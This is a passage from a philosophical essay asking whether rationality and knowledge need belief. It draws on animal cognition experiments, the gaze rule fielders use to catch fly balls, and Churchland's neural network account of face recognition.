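Michael Rescorla suggests that the dog could have a mental map with a probability attached to each road. Suppose that the three roads are equally likely at first, and that the dog's nose misses a fresh trail one time in ten. After it has sniffed roads A and B and smelled nothing, each of them keeps a tenth of its original weight, while C keeps all of it:

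P(C) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

At 83 percent, the dog should probably run at once, because stopping to sniff would give the prey time to escape. If rain had washed out the scent so that the dog missed half of all trails, the figure would be only 50 percent and another sniff would make more sense. A dog that used logic but doubted its premises might also hesitate in the rain, so hesitation alone wouldn't tell us which explanation was right.

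Melis and Monsó favour the view that at least some animals use logical inference, based on an argument by Tyler Burge. Apes exclude possibilities when working out where something is, what caused a noise and whether a hidden object is still there. Bermúdez's account would need a new pair of contraries for each subject, and Rescorla's would need principles specific to each kind of map, whereas a single grasp of "or" and "not" covers them all. This argument is reasonable, but evolution doesn't always produce one general mechanism rather than several special ones.

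The choice between these explanations makes little difference to someone hoping to avoid belief, because in both the dog represents where the prey is or isn't. Rescorla's map avoids logic, but it represents the prey as probably being somewhere and guides the dog accordingly, so its probabilities look very much like credences. Bermúdez's dog represents the prey as absent from a road. An explanation without belief would need something like a fixed habit of running on after two failed sniffs, and a single story can't rule out such a habit.

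### Two cups and four

Josep Call tested a version of the crossroads problem in the laboratory in 2004. He gave 30 great apes of four species a choice between two cups, one of which contained food. In some trials he showed them only that one cup was empty. In others he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the other cup more often than chance. Control tests suggested that they weren't simply drawn to noisy cups or put off by a shaken cup that made no noise.

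They could still have succeeded by avoiding the empty cup and taking whatever was left. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore used four cups in a 2016 study of young children. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, and showed the child that A was empty. B now certainly held a sticker, while C and D each had an even chance of holding one. A child who only avoided A would choose B a third of the time. Three- to five-year-olds tended to choose B, but children of two and a half did not.

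Carey and Brian Leahy later suggested that animals and very young children imagine the food in one possible place and then treat that as a fact. Such a searcher might imagine the sticker in C, and would then be equally likely to choose C or B. Jones and Call (2024) tested this idea in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. An experimenter put a grape under one of two cups and let a chimpanzee choose a cup. She then replaced the other cup with half a grape, and the chimpanzee could keep its choice or take the smaller reward. In some trials the chimpanzee had watched her hide the grape, and in others a screen blocked its view. In a later experiment the chimpanzees never saw the grape being hidden, but they saw what was in the cup they hadn't chosen.

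| What the chimpanzee had seen | Expected value of its cup | Average rate of taking the half grape |
|---|---|---|
| The grape going under a cup | 1 grape, if it chose that cup | 11% |
| Neither the hiding nor the other cup's contents | ½ grape | 53% |
| The other cup was empty | 1 grape | 13% |
| The other cup held the grape | Nothing | 71% |

These averages come from nine chimpanzees in each experiment, though not exactly the same nine. If the chimpanzees had treated a guess as a fact, they would have kept their cup as readily after a hidden baiting as after a visible one. Instead, they divided their choices almost evenly when the two options were worth the same. An earlier version of the test with the unchosen cup gave a weaker result that wasn't statistically significant overall, although one chimpanzee, Velu, got all 24 trials right.

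The results are good evidence that chimpanzees connect what is in one cup with what is in the other. But as Jones and Call acknowledge, the chimpanzees may have been adjusting a probability rather than making a deduction. The four-cup test can't distinguish between these explanations either, since a searcher with a good map of probabilities would also choose B.

### Changing one's mind

In these tests a chimpanzee responds to one piece of evidence. A rational believer should also be able to weigh conflicting evidence. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published "Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs" in *Science*. They ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*. A chimpanzee received a clue about which container held food and chose one, then received another clue and could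 change its choice. Seeing the food was a strong clue and hearing something rattle was a weak one.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on this research, reports results from two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the animals switched their choice more often when the strong clue followed the weak one than when the order was reversed. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This rules out the possibility that the chimpanzees always followed the latest clue or always stuck with their first choice.

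It doesn't yet rule out a simple tally, which we could build from a few counters and a switch. Suppose seeing food adds three points to a container and hearing a rattle adds one. A chimpanzee that always went to the container with more points would keep its first choice when a weak clue followed a strong one, and switch when a strong clue followed a weak one.

The experiment on what epistemologists call undermining defeaters is harder to explain in this way. An undermining defeater takes away a reason for believing something without giving a reason to believe the opposite. In the sound version, a chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose the container it came from. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or, in comparison trials, a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter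 then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the stone or picture explained away the clue, and the effect was about the same for sight and sound.

The leaf matters because an animal that just disliked containers with inedible things in them would have rejected the container with the leaf too. To get the right answer, a tally has to remove the point for the rattle when a stone appears but keep it when a leaf appears, and remove the point for seeing the apple when the apple turns out to be a picture. We could write a separate rule for each case, and the behaviour doesn't prove that chimpanzees lack such rules. But a tally that dealt with new cases of this kind would need to record which clue had earned each point and what else might have caused that clue. Those records could be accurate or inaccurate,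 and they would combine with other records to guide the choice, so it is hard to say what distinguishes them from beliefs.

Engelmann draws a stronger conclusion, saying in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Melis and Monsó had already argued that responding to certain defeaters takes reflection, because the animal has to identify something as evidence and judge it misleading. Responding to the stone may not require this, since a chimpanzee might think only about stones, food and noises, and never about evidence as such. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees that the chimpanzees show a complex awareness but takes no position on its content, and suggests that they may think mainly in pictures.

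Other animals have done less well on a related test. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues let two-year-old children, dogs and pigs watch one person who always indicated where a reward was and another who was right only half the time. The unreliable person then indicated a place in a new way. Anyone who had judged that person unreliable should have been less willing to follow, but according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the reliable and unreliable person. Two-year-olds plainly have beliefs, so failing the test doesn't show that dogs have none.

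In *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, Proust (2006) would rather leave belief out of the study of animals. She thinks that everyday talk of beliefs and desires evolved to help people justify themselves to one another, and that it misses much of what controls action even in humans. She instead defines rationality as a disposition of systems that use cognition to survive in a changing environment, which excludes bacteria because they survive without cognition. An animal's strategy can be irrational because it ignores something the animal knows well, but the animal is still rational in this wider sense if it can correct its strategies when they fail.

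This is the closest thing here to a standard of rationality without belief, and we can test for it by changing an animal's surroundings and seeing whether it adapts. But Proust explains cognition as storing, or representing, in memory the constraints an animal has met, so she may have renamed the beliefs of simpler creatures rather than replaced them.

### Reasons that stay in one place

Perhaps the trouble comes from treating belief as something a creature has in full or not at all. Hurley places many animals between a simple response to a stimulus and full conceptual thought. At one extreme, a dog that has learned to salivate where its food arrives will go on salivating even if this makes the experimenter withhold the food. It isn't salivating in order to be fed, so it has no reason for salivating. At the other extreme, a person with full conceptual abilities can use what she has learned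 in one situation in any other, however remote from her present needs.

Hurley discusses chimpanzees that had to point to the smaller of two piles of sweets to receive the larger. They kept pointing to the larger pile, even after many trials. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, the chimpanzees were able to point to the smaller number. On Hurley's view, they had a reason of their own for choosing the smaller quantity, even though it was available to them when they dealt with symbols but not when they looked at food.

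This suits the dog at the crossroads, which may be able to exclude roads by scent but be hopeless at excluding cups by sound. Davidson would take such a gap as a sign that the dog has no beliefs, and Brandom would probably agree, because its states don't connect freely with others as premises and conclusions. Hurley can say that the dog has a reason to take the third road while leaving open whether it could do anything similar elsewhere. But she thinks having reasons takes more than a complicated enough set of dispositions. The dog must also be able to make mistakes by its own standards, as it would if it wanted the prey, had smelled it on the left-hand road and ran to the right.

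## Catching a ball without representing its path

The dog at the crossroads seems to need some record of where its prey might be, but a dog chasing a Frisbee may need less than that. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008), in *Paradoxical pop-ups*, cite evidence that dogs catch Frisbees by the method baseball players use to catch fly balls, which are balls hit high into the air. On the leading account, a player keeps her eyes on the ball and runs at whatever speed makes her angle of gaze change in a particular way, without working out where the ball will land.

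### The angle of gaze

Seville Chapman worked out the geometry in 1968. Suppose that a ball starts at eye level, travels towards a fielder at horizontal speed v, and comes back down to eye level after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is

y = ½gt(T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the fielder is standing where the ball will come down, its horizontal distance from her is

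x = v(T − t)

Her angle of gaze, α, is the angle between her line of sight and the horizontal. Its tangent is the height divided by the distance, so T − t cancels out:

tan α = y ÷ x = gt ÷ (2v)

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. At 20 m/s it rises by 9.81 ÷ 40, or about 0.245, each second. The angle also keeps rising, even while the ball is falling, but more and more slowly. It reaches about 14° after one second, 26° after two and 36° after three.

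The tangent changes differently for someone standing in the wrong place. These are its values for a ball that travels at 20 m/s and stays in the air for three seconds.

| Time | Ball will land 6 m in front of her | Ball will land where she stands | Ball will land 6 m behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.53 |

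If the rise is slowing down, she should run forward, and if it is speeding up, she should run back.

Chapman assumed that the ball follows a perfect parabola and that the fielder runs at a constant speed. Neither is realistic, since air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, explain why the method works anyway. At every moment,

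x = y ÷ tan α

If the fielder keeps tan α rising steadily, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level. The height y is then zero, so x must be zero too, which means she has reached the ball. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path. The fielder has to be fast enough, but she doesn't have to know g, v or T.

### Do fielders really do this?

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls towards each catcher, to land between 10 metres in front of him and 10 metres behind. The catchers' running speeds followed no common pattern. On long runs they accelerated all the way, and on short ones they sped up and then slowed down. But tan α rose at a nearly constant rate. Only three of a sample of 42 successful catches departed reliably from a constant rate.

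The fielders were also still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the researchers fired the ball more steeply, so that it took about four seconds to come down instead of three, a fielder covering the same distance ran more slowly rather than getting there early and waiting. Arriving just in time would be a pointless risk for someone who knew where the ball would land, although McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that they didn't test what the fielders knew.

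Simpler rules work less well. A fielder who kept his angle of gaze constant would start by backing away from a ball that was going to land in front of him. A fielder who let the angle, rather than its tangent, rise at a constant rate would run back too slowly to reach some balls that skilled fielders catch.

A more serious rival is the view that fielders predict the landing point. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a claim by Chodosh and colleagues that players like Willie Mays look at the ball, run to the right place at full speed and wait there. A third theory is that fielders run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) compared the three theories by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The results matched only the gaze rule. Warren told Brown University (2010)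 that this went against the popular idea that people control their movements with a mental model of the world and its physical laws.

More recent evidence favours prediction. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) made gravity 10 percent stronger or weaker in virtual reality. Participants' paths changed in ways that the gaze rule couldn't explain, even with extra adjustable quantities. A predictive model fitted their paths better. It uses gravity and the ball's size to keep updating an estimate of where and when the ball will land. In normal gravity the two accounts predict almost the same paths, which may be why earlier experiments didn't reveal the difference.

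This is a problem for the gaze rule as a complete account of how people catch. But the analysis used data from only 11 people, the balls landed just three metres from where they started, and nobody had to catch anything. Aguado and López-Moliner also lean towards the view that people needn't represent gravity internally, since a combination of visual cues could reveal it. Even if people catch differently, McBeath and colleagues mention working robots that use the gaze rule, so a system can catch balls without predicting where they will land.

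### Rationality without content

Radical enactivists hold that basic cognition is skilled interaction with one's surroundings and has no content, so nothing in it is accurate or inaccurate. Rolla (2019), in *Reconceiving Rationality*, extends this view to rationality. His account, radically enactive rationality, holds that an organism acts rationally insofar as it keeps interacting proficiently with its environment, coordinating its abilities to suit the circumstances. In his example, an overheated mammal should get into nearby water if it is cool, but look for shade if the water is boiling. An animal that can cool itself in both situations is more rational than one that can do so in only one.

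Rolla distinguishes three senses of "rational". A person is rational, as opposed to arational, if she can be assessed as rational or irrational at all, which is roughly what Davidson meant by the word. A belief is rational if the believer can support it by reasoning, or is at least sensitive to such reasoning. An action is rational if it is an efficient way of reaching a goal, whatever the agent believed beforehand. Rolla bases his account on this third sense. In Hurley's account, animals have reasons for what they do, if only in certain contexts, or "islands", but Rolla allows for rational action without any reasons.

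Rolla also separates rationality from reasoning, which he defines as using abilities that involve content according to rules. Reasoning can be a way of acting rationally, as when someone defends her beliefs well in conversation, but it isn't the only way. Rolla cites research on Menominee and European-American anglers who fish in the same part of Wisconsin with the same methods. The Menominee tend to group fish by habitat and the European-Americans by appearance, so they reason differently about which fish would get a disease, but nothing suggests that either group is better at catching fish.

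A fielder who uses the gaze rule fits Rolla's account well, though he doesn't discuss ball catching. A change in how fast tan α is rising triggers a change in her speed, and she succeeds if the ball is within reach when it comes down. We can measure her reliability over any range of balls without asking what she believes about their paths.

Her beliefs may well be false. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who were good at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics student who worked it out on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze. In another experiment, nine people caught balls while thinking about their angle of gaze and then chose a description of how it had changed. On the catch closest to eye level, when the angle had risen throughout, six said that it rose and then stayed constant, and two said that it dropped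 sharply at the end. Anyone who ran so as to make their gaze rise and then fall would miss the ball. These people caught it because their beliefs about the angle didn't control how they ran.

### Heuristics and unreflective action

Gigerenzer's shopper looks only at the first and last items in a catalogue. She is using a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores most of the available information. Peter Todd and Gigerenzer call such rules ecologically rational when they suit the environment where people use them. Rolla objects that following some cues and ignoring others is still reasoning. This seems right about the shopper, who compares two items, but less right about the fielder, who may compare nothing. We can ask whether the gaze rule suits the flight of baseballs without supposing that the fielder reasons, so ecological rationality may be closer to Rolla's view than he thinks.

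In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without knowing whether she hopes to reach the door in time or to make the driver notice her and wait. There is a good reason for her to run, but she isn't aware of it as a reason. Butterfill thinks rats act in this unreflective way when they press a lever to get sugar solution.

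A fielder's changes of speed are unreflective too, even if she has excellent reasons for going after the ball. But unreflective action can still involve belief. Butterfill accepts that people who act on information have beliefs, or informational states of some kind, because they can still use the information when its source is gone. This argument is weaker for a fielder who watches the ball the whole time.

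In other cases, awareness of reasons affects whether an action is rational. Butterfill imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. If she happened to be impressed, Tom would have achieved his goal but still acted irrationally, given what he knew. An account that assesses only how proficiently people reach their goals would miss this irrationality.

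### What a missed catch gets wrong

McLeod and Dienes compared two balls that landed about six metres behind where a fielder started. He caught one but set off too slowly for the other, and tan α rose faster and faster. He kept accelerating, as the gaze rule requires, but the ball passed just beyond his outstretched hand. It is hard to say what he was mistaken about, because he responded correctly to the angle but didn't run fast enough.

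Pop-ups, which go almost straight up, cause a different kind of failure. They spin so fast that the air pushes them sideways, and near the top their path can form a sharp point or even a loop. McBeath and colleagues calculated that a fielder using the gaze rule would run back and forth under such a ball, as professional players sometimes do. The researchers attribute this to the odd path and the normally reliable strategy rather than to the fielder. The fielder is responding to a real change in her angle of gaze, but that response isn't reliable for balls that move this way.

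If fielders predict where and when the ball will land, some of their failures come from being wrong about something, such as when it will arrive. When gravity was stronger than normal, Aguado and López-Moliner's participants tended to overestimate how long the ball would take to reach them. So to tell whether a fielder who missed was mistaken in this sense, we have to know how she was guiding her run.

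Whether she failed depends on which part of the task we assess. A ball once bounced off José Canseco's head for a home run, and McBeath and colleagues count this as a catch because he had run to the right place. In *The generalized optic acceleration cancellation theory of catching*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) explain that fielders use one strategy to get within reach of the ball and another to move their hands to it.

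### Is tracking the angle already representation?

To follow the gaze rule, a fielder needs some internal signal of whether the rise of tan α is speeding up or slowing down. Distorting glasses might make her run back for a ball that was about to land in front of her, and we would naturally say that the signal was wrong. Reed and colleagues think that the connections between neurons represent the rule, though not in symbols or concepts. They describe a simulated network that evolved the same strategy in about 50 generations, as researchers bred from the versions that got closest to the ball.

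Rolla considers a similar objection from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. He replies that states inside an organism may merely vary reliably with conditions outside it. An observer can use one to predict the other and can call a good match accurate, but the content then belongs to the observer's description, not to the organism.

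This is a good reply to anyone who infers content from reliable variation alone, since rust varies reliably with damp without representing it. It is less effective against Millikan's theory of error, which bases a signal's content on what made it useful in the past. Rolla appeals to a history of success to explain why an organism's abilities are its own, so he needs some other reason to deny that this history gives the organism's signals content.

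Someone who wants to do without belief can accept that the fielder's signal represents how her angle of gaze is changing, since it could do so without representing the ball's path. Reed and colleagues also hold that the rule can't combine freely with other representations, so it isn't a belief by Brandom's standard.

### Proficient by what standard?

Rolla needs a standard of proficiency, and he argues that living things produce their own. An organism has to keep itself alive, and it develops norms by learning or evolving to seek what helps it and avoid what harms it. He accepts that even a snail is therefore rational to some degree, though it can cope with far fewer changes than a person can. A Roomba vacuum cleaner isn't rational, because its norms come from its designers. By the same reasoning, neither is a robot that catches balls with the gaze rule, even if its dispositions exactly match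 a fielder's.

Self-maintenance explains why an overheated animal should cool down, but not why an outfielder should catch the ball, since her life doesn't depend on it. The standard for her actions comes from the game and from her desires. Rolla's one general prescription is to achieve desired ends more efficiently, but Davidson would say that a creature with desires must also have beliefs.

A fielder can't use the gaze rule to decide whether to go after a ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that people don't use it to judge whether they can reach one. Sometimes she should let even a catchable ball drop. If the score is tied in the last inning, with fewer than two batters out and an opponent on third base, catching a ball hit deep into foul territory may give that runner time to score the winning run. The gaze rule is enough to get the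 fielder to the ball, but she has to know the score to see why she should let it drop.

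## A face-recognition network judged without beliefs

The philosopher Paul Churchland, who argued that everyday psychology is badly false, thinks that most human knowledge doesn't take the form of belief. Some actions do seem to depend on beliefs, as when a fielder lets a foul ball drop because the score is tied. *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?*, a chapter of Churchland's *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), keeps Goldman's idea that knowledge depends on reliable processes but gives up both belief and truth. It is the most direct attempt to carry out the replacement project.

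Churchland starts with cases of knowledge that seem to involve no beliefs. An octopus sees and feels its way among kelp and rocks, and he calls it "romantic nonsense" to suppose that its senses produce one belief after another. He also describes spending an hour at his workshop lathe, shaping a small lead disk for a gyroscope. His eyes guided his hands throughout, but he may not have formed a single belief during that hour, except perhaps about when his wife would be home for dinner. If perceiving consists in forming beliefs, he asks, how many do we form each second, and does each sense form its own?

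These examples work well against the view that a belief is a sentence stored in the head, but less well against Schwitzgebel's account of belief. While he was shaping the disk, Churchland would have been surprised to find it made of wood, and would have said "lead" if someone had asked. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing that the disk is lead means having enough dispositions like these, so there is no need to count beliefs per second. The octopus is a harder case because it has fewer of these dispositions. Davidson would agree that it has no beliefs, since it has no language. But he would conclude that it isn't rational, while Churchland concludes that it knows a great deal without believing anything.

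### People who have lost language

Churchland's other main example is global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language. He says that people with this condition can still play chess, cook dinner, drive across the state and shop from a list of pictures. He infers that they no longer have propositional attitudes but keep most of their knowledge of the world.

Some recent evidence supports him. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), by a group that includes Rosemary Varley and Evelina Fedorenko, describes two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed most of the brain areas that normally handle language. Neither could name any pictures aloud, but they did almost as well as healthy people at judging whether events shown in drawings were plausible. The language areas are active when healthy people do this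 task, but evidently people can do it without them.

But both patients had kept some language. They were good at matching words to pictures, and S.A. could write the names of 24 of 60 pictured items. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) argues that in most of the well-known cases of preserved reasoning, the patients have lost grammar but kept many words, and may still talk to themselves silently. People who can hardly match words to pictures reason much worse.

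People with global aphasia differ in how well they retain other abilities. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* (2017) describes a study of 17 such patients by van Mourik and colleagues. One group had almost normal abilities, another had trouble with attention and recognition, and a third was severely impaired. *Non-Verbal Working Memory in Post-Stroke Motor Aphasia* (2025) reports poorer memory for touch and position among patients with milder aphasia, even though their general intelligence matched that of the comparison group. Churchland's claim that most abilities remain "robustly intact" in people with global aphasia is therefore true of some of them but not all. The cases of impairment don't show that reasoning needs language, since a large stroke can damage several abilities at once.

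Even the best-preserved patients, S.A. and P.R., are better evidence for belief without language than for knowledge without belief. Losing language means losing belief only if belief requires language, and Roskies gave good reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who looks at a drawing and judges that such a thing wouldn't happen seems to have a belief about what happens.

### Faces as points in a space

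Churchland draws on artificial neural networks to explain what knowledge is, if it isn't belief. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each with a level of activation. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection and adds up the results. The unit's activation depends on this total. Training adjusts the weights.

His main example is a network for photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, so its first layer has 4,096 units. They feed a middle layer of 80 units, which feeds a few output units that indicate whether the picture shows a face and, if so, whose it is and of which sex. Each photograph produces a pattern of 80 activation levels in the middle layer, and we can treat these 80 numbers as the coordinates of a point in an 80-dimensional space. The distance between two points a and b is

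d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₈₀ − b₈₀)²]

This is the ordinary formula for distance on a flat map, with 80 coordinates instead of two.

Before training, Churchland says, the points are scattered at random. Afterwards, the points for pictures without faces lie in one small region. Men's and women's faces occupy separate but neighbouring regions, and different pictures of the same person cluster around a typical point. When the researchers covered a fifth of the face of a woman called Mary, including her eyes, the network still identified her, and its middle layer had filled in eyes much like hers. Churchland describes this as a disposition to respond to an incomplete picture as if it were complete.

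Churchland credits the network to Cottrell and Metcalfe, but his details don't quite match theirs. In *EMPATH*, they used 40 middle units and 160 photographs of 20 students. They first trained the network to reproduce each photograph from the 40 numbers its middle units produced, which required it to find regularities in the photographs. Other units then learned to identify the person from those 40 numbers, and got only one photograph wrong. *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction* (Fleming and Cottrell, 1990) tested a similar network on 64 pictures of faces and 13 of other things, and also on incomplete pictures, which is closer to what Churchland describes. The number of units doesn't affect his argument. The small size of these early networks doesn't affect it either, since *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole and Castillo, 2021) reports that much larger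 ones now recognise faces in everyday photographs as well as people do.

### Two conditions for knowledge

A point in this space is neither true nor false, so Churchland needs another success condition, which he takes from maps. A road map of Los Angeles is accurate insofar as the distances on it are proportional to the distances between the real roads and junctions. Similarly, he says, the network's space is accurate insofar as the distances between its points match the real similarities between faces. On this view, content depends on structural resemblance. It belongs to the space as a whole, because a single point, like a dot on a blank sheet of paper, represents nothing by itself.

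On this view, a map can be accurate without any causal connection to what it represents. Churchland imagines spilling a spoonful of spaghetti on a sheet of paper, where the strands happen to land in the exact pattern of the Los Angeles freeways. They form an accurate map, but nobody should trust it without checking it against a better one, and it isn't knowledge. He therefore counts a space as general knowledge only if it preserves the relevant relations among things in the world and comes from a process that reliably produces roughly accurate spaces.

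He sets a similar pair of conditions for a particular perception, such as recognising Mary.

| Account | What succeeds or fails | Success condition | What rules out luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | A belief | It is true | The process mostly produces true beliefs |
| Churchland on general knowledge | A whole space | Its distances match real similarities | The learning process reliably produces accurate spaces |
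| Churchland on perception | One pattern of activation | Its cause is of the kind that the space assigns to that point | The connections reliably produce successful patterns |

Causes matter again in the last row. If a photograph of Mary produces a point in Janet's region, the network is mistaken because Mary caused a pattern that stands for Janet. Churchland compares this with a car's navigation system. The stored map would be just as accurate without the satellites, but the system needs them, or some other link to the world, to show where the car is.

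Resemblance may not be enough even for the stored map. Churchland points out that a record of ancient canals on Mars could happen to match the Los Angeles freeways exactly. Suppose such a record leaves out one canal. It is then a faulty map of Mars but a perfect map of Los Angeles. We can't tell from its structure alone whether it contains an error, because we also have to know what it is a map of. Churchland writes of the "relevant" domain but doesn't explain what makes a domain relevant. A function of the kind Millikan describes could explain this, but the explanation would then depend on the map's history.

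Swampman, Davidson's accidental double, has mental spaces that match the world as well as Davidson's do. On this account he can therefore be right or wrong about what he sees, though he couldn't be on Millikan's theory. But no reliable process produced those spaces, so they aren't general knowledge. His perceptions still seem to meet both conditions in the last row, because his connections reliably produce successful patterns. So, oddly, he could know that there is a glass door in front of him without knowing anything about doors in general.

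Churchland rejected a simpler success condition, on which a representation counts as knowledge if it leads to successful behaviour. He did so partly because "behavioural success" is vague and because representations guide behaviour together, which makes them hard to grade one at a time. His main reason was that we want to explain people's successes by what they know. For example, a cook finds the salt in the dark because she knows her kitchen. That explanation would be empty if knowing the kitchen just meant being able to find things in it.

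The account may still involve beliefs. Churchland calls the network's space its conceptual framework. The region for Mary's face lies inside the region for women's faces, which lies inside the region for faces, so a network that identifies Mary also classifies her as a woman. This is a little like the inferential connections that Brandom requires for concepts, though the network can't defend its answer when challenged. Churchland has good reason to say that nothing in the network resembles a sentence, but Schwitzgebel's account of belief doesn't require sentences in the head, and the space still represents how things are and guides what the network does.

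### Different spaces, equal scores

Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman (2011), in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, think we can judge a network's reliability without asking whether its space matches anything. They trained networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Damaged files reduced their set from 101 photographs to 89. Each network had 60 middle units and a single output unit, and an output above 0.5 counted as "male".

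| Network | Photographs for training | Photographs for testing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | The other 45 | About 89% |
| Second | 45 | The other 44 | About 89% |
| Third and fourth | All 89 | The same 89 | 100% |

To compare the networks' spaces, the researchers drew cluster plots. A cluster plot joins each face to its nearest neighbour, averages each pair, joins each average to its nearest neighbour, and so on until everything belongs to one tree. The first two networks had equal scores but noticeably different trees, possibly because they had learned from different photographs. The third and fourth networks' trees also differed, even though both networks had learned from the same photographs, starting from different random weights.

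For Churchland, the distances in a network's space make up its theory of faces, so these networks had different theories and did equally well. Guarini and colleagues note that this separates his kind of accuracy from truth, since two theories that contradict each other can't both be true. They also argue that reliability doesn't depend on his kind of accuracy. We would judge a network's reliability by how well it classifies faces, before we learned anything about its space. When we say that a two-year-old knows how to tell boys from girls by their faces, we mean that she does it well and reliably. Churchland could insist that every good classifier must have an accurate space, but if good classification is our only evidence of that accuracy, the accuracy adds little to our account of reliability.

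This seems right about reliability. We can work out a network's score from its labels and the photographs alone. The score doesn't depend on what the network represents, which suits someone who wants to do without belief. But the researchers now set the success condition by deciding that the output should indicate sex. As with the frog, a different target could give a different score. Churchland sought a standard in the relation between the network and real faces, and Guarini and colleagues offer no replacement for that standard.

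### Which distance?

Guarini and colleagues also ask how to measure distance in the network's space. Churchland seems to assume straight-line distance, but another option is city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. Suppose that, in a simplified space with two coordinates, Ann's face is at (0, 0), Beth's at (3, 3) and Carol's at (0, 5).

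| Ann's distance from | Straight line | City block |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | 4.2 | 6 |
| Carol | 5 | 5 |

Ann is closer to Beth by straight-line distance and to Carol by city-block distance. If Ann really looks more like Beth, the space is accurate by the first measure and inaccurate by the second, although the network is the same. The output unit responds to some differences between patterns and ignores others, so we could use its responses to choose a measure. But accuracy would then depend on the network's behaviour, and Churchland wanted a standard independent of behaviour.

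### What Churchland can say

Churchland's book already contains most of a reply. He holds that a network can tell faces apart "because, and only because" it has acquired systematic information about them. The information explains the score, even if we can measure the score first. He also accepts that one city can have many accurate maps that may have little in common, such as a street map, a helicopter pilot's map of peaks and masts, and a plan of the sewers. Two networks could likewise pick up different real similarities among the same faces.

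He can also measure how different two spaces are. For each pair of faces, let D be the distance between them in one network and D′ the distance in the other. Then

similarity = 1 − the average of |D − D′| ÷ (D + D′)

A score of 1 means that all the distances are the same. Two spaces can score close to 1 even when their cluster plots differ. Suppose that three faces lie on a line at 0, 10 and 21 in one network, and at 0, 11 and 20 in another. Cluster plots join the closest faces first, so one tree pairs the first two faces and the other pairs the last two. But the distances are 10, 11 and 21 in one network and 11, 9 and 20 in the other, which gives a similarity of 0.94. Guarini and colleagues report cluster plots rather than a score of this kind, so their networks' spaces may have been more alike than they look.

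They anticipate part of the reply by distinguishing the network's reliability from the source of that reliability, which they say preserved similarities may help to explain. But if any of a hundred sets of similarities would have worked equally well, we can say only that the network succeeded because it preserved one of them. We can explain a road map's success much better, because the map works only if it gets one particular set of distances roughly right.

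Even a weak explanation is useful when circumstances change. Suppose one network relies on hair and another on the shape of the jaw, and both get 89 percent right on the researchers' photographs. The first would fail on photographs of long-haired men, and the second might not. We could discover this by testing them, but someone who understood their spaces could predict it. A network's score shows how reliable it is over a given range of circumstances, but to predict how it will do outside that range we need something like the structure Churchland describes.

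### Do separate networks converge?

If separately trained networks all ended up with similar spaces, it would be less likely that a hundred different sets of similarities work equally well. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the idea is that images, texts and sounds are partial observations of one reality, so networks that learn well from any of them should arrive at the same underlying structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses another possible cause, which is that training tends to produce simple representations.

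Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence depended on the size of the networks. Two unrelated networks can look somewhat alike by chance, and on several common measures this chance similarity grows with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons and two of 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items between the two networks and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairings produced.

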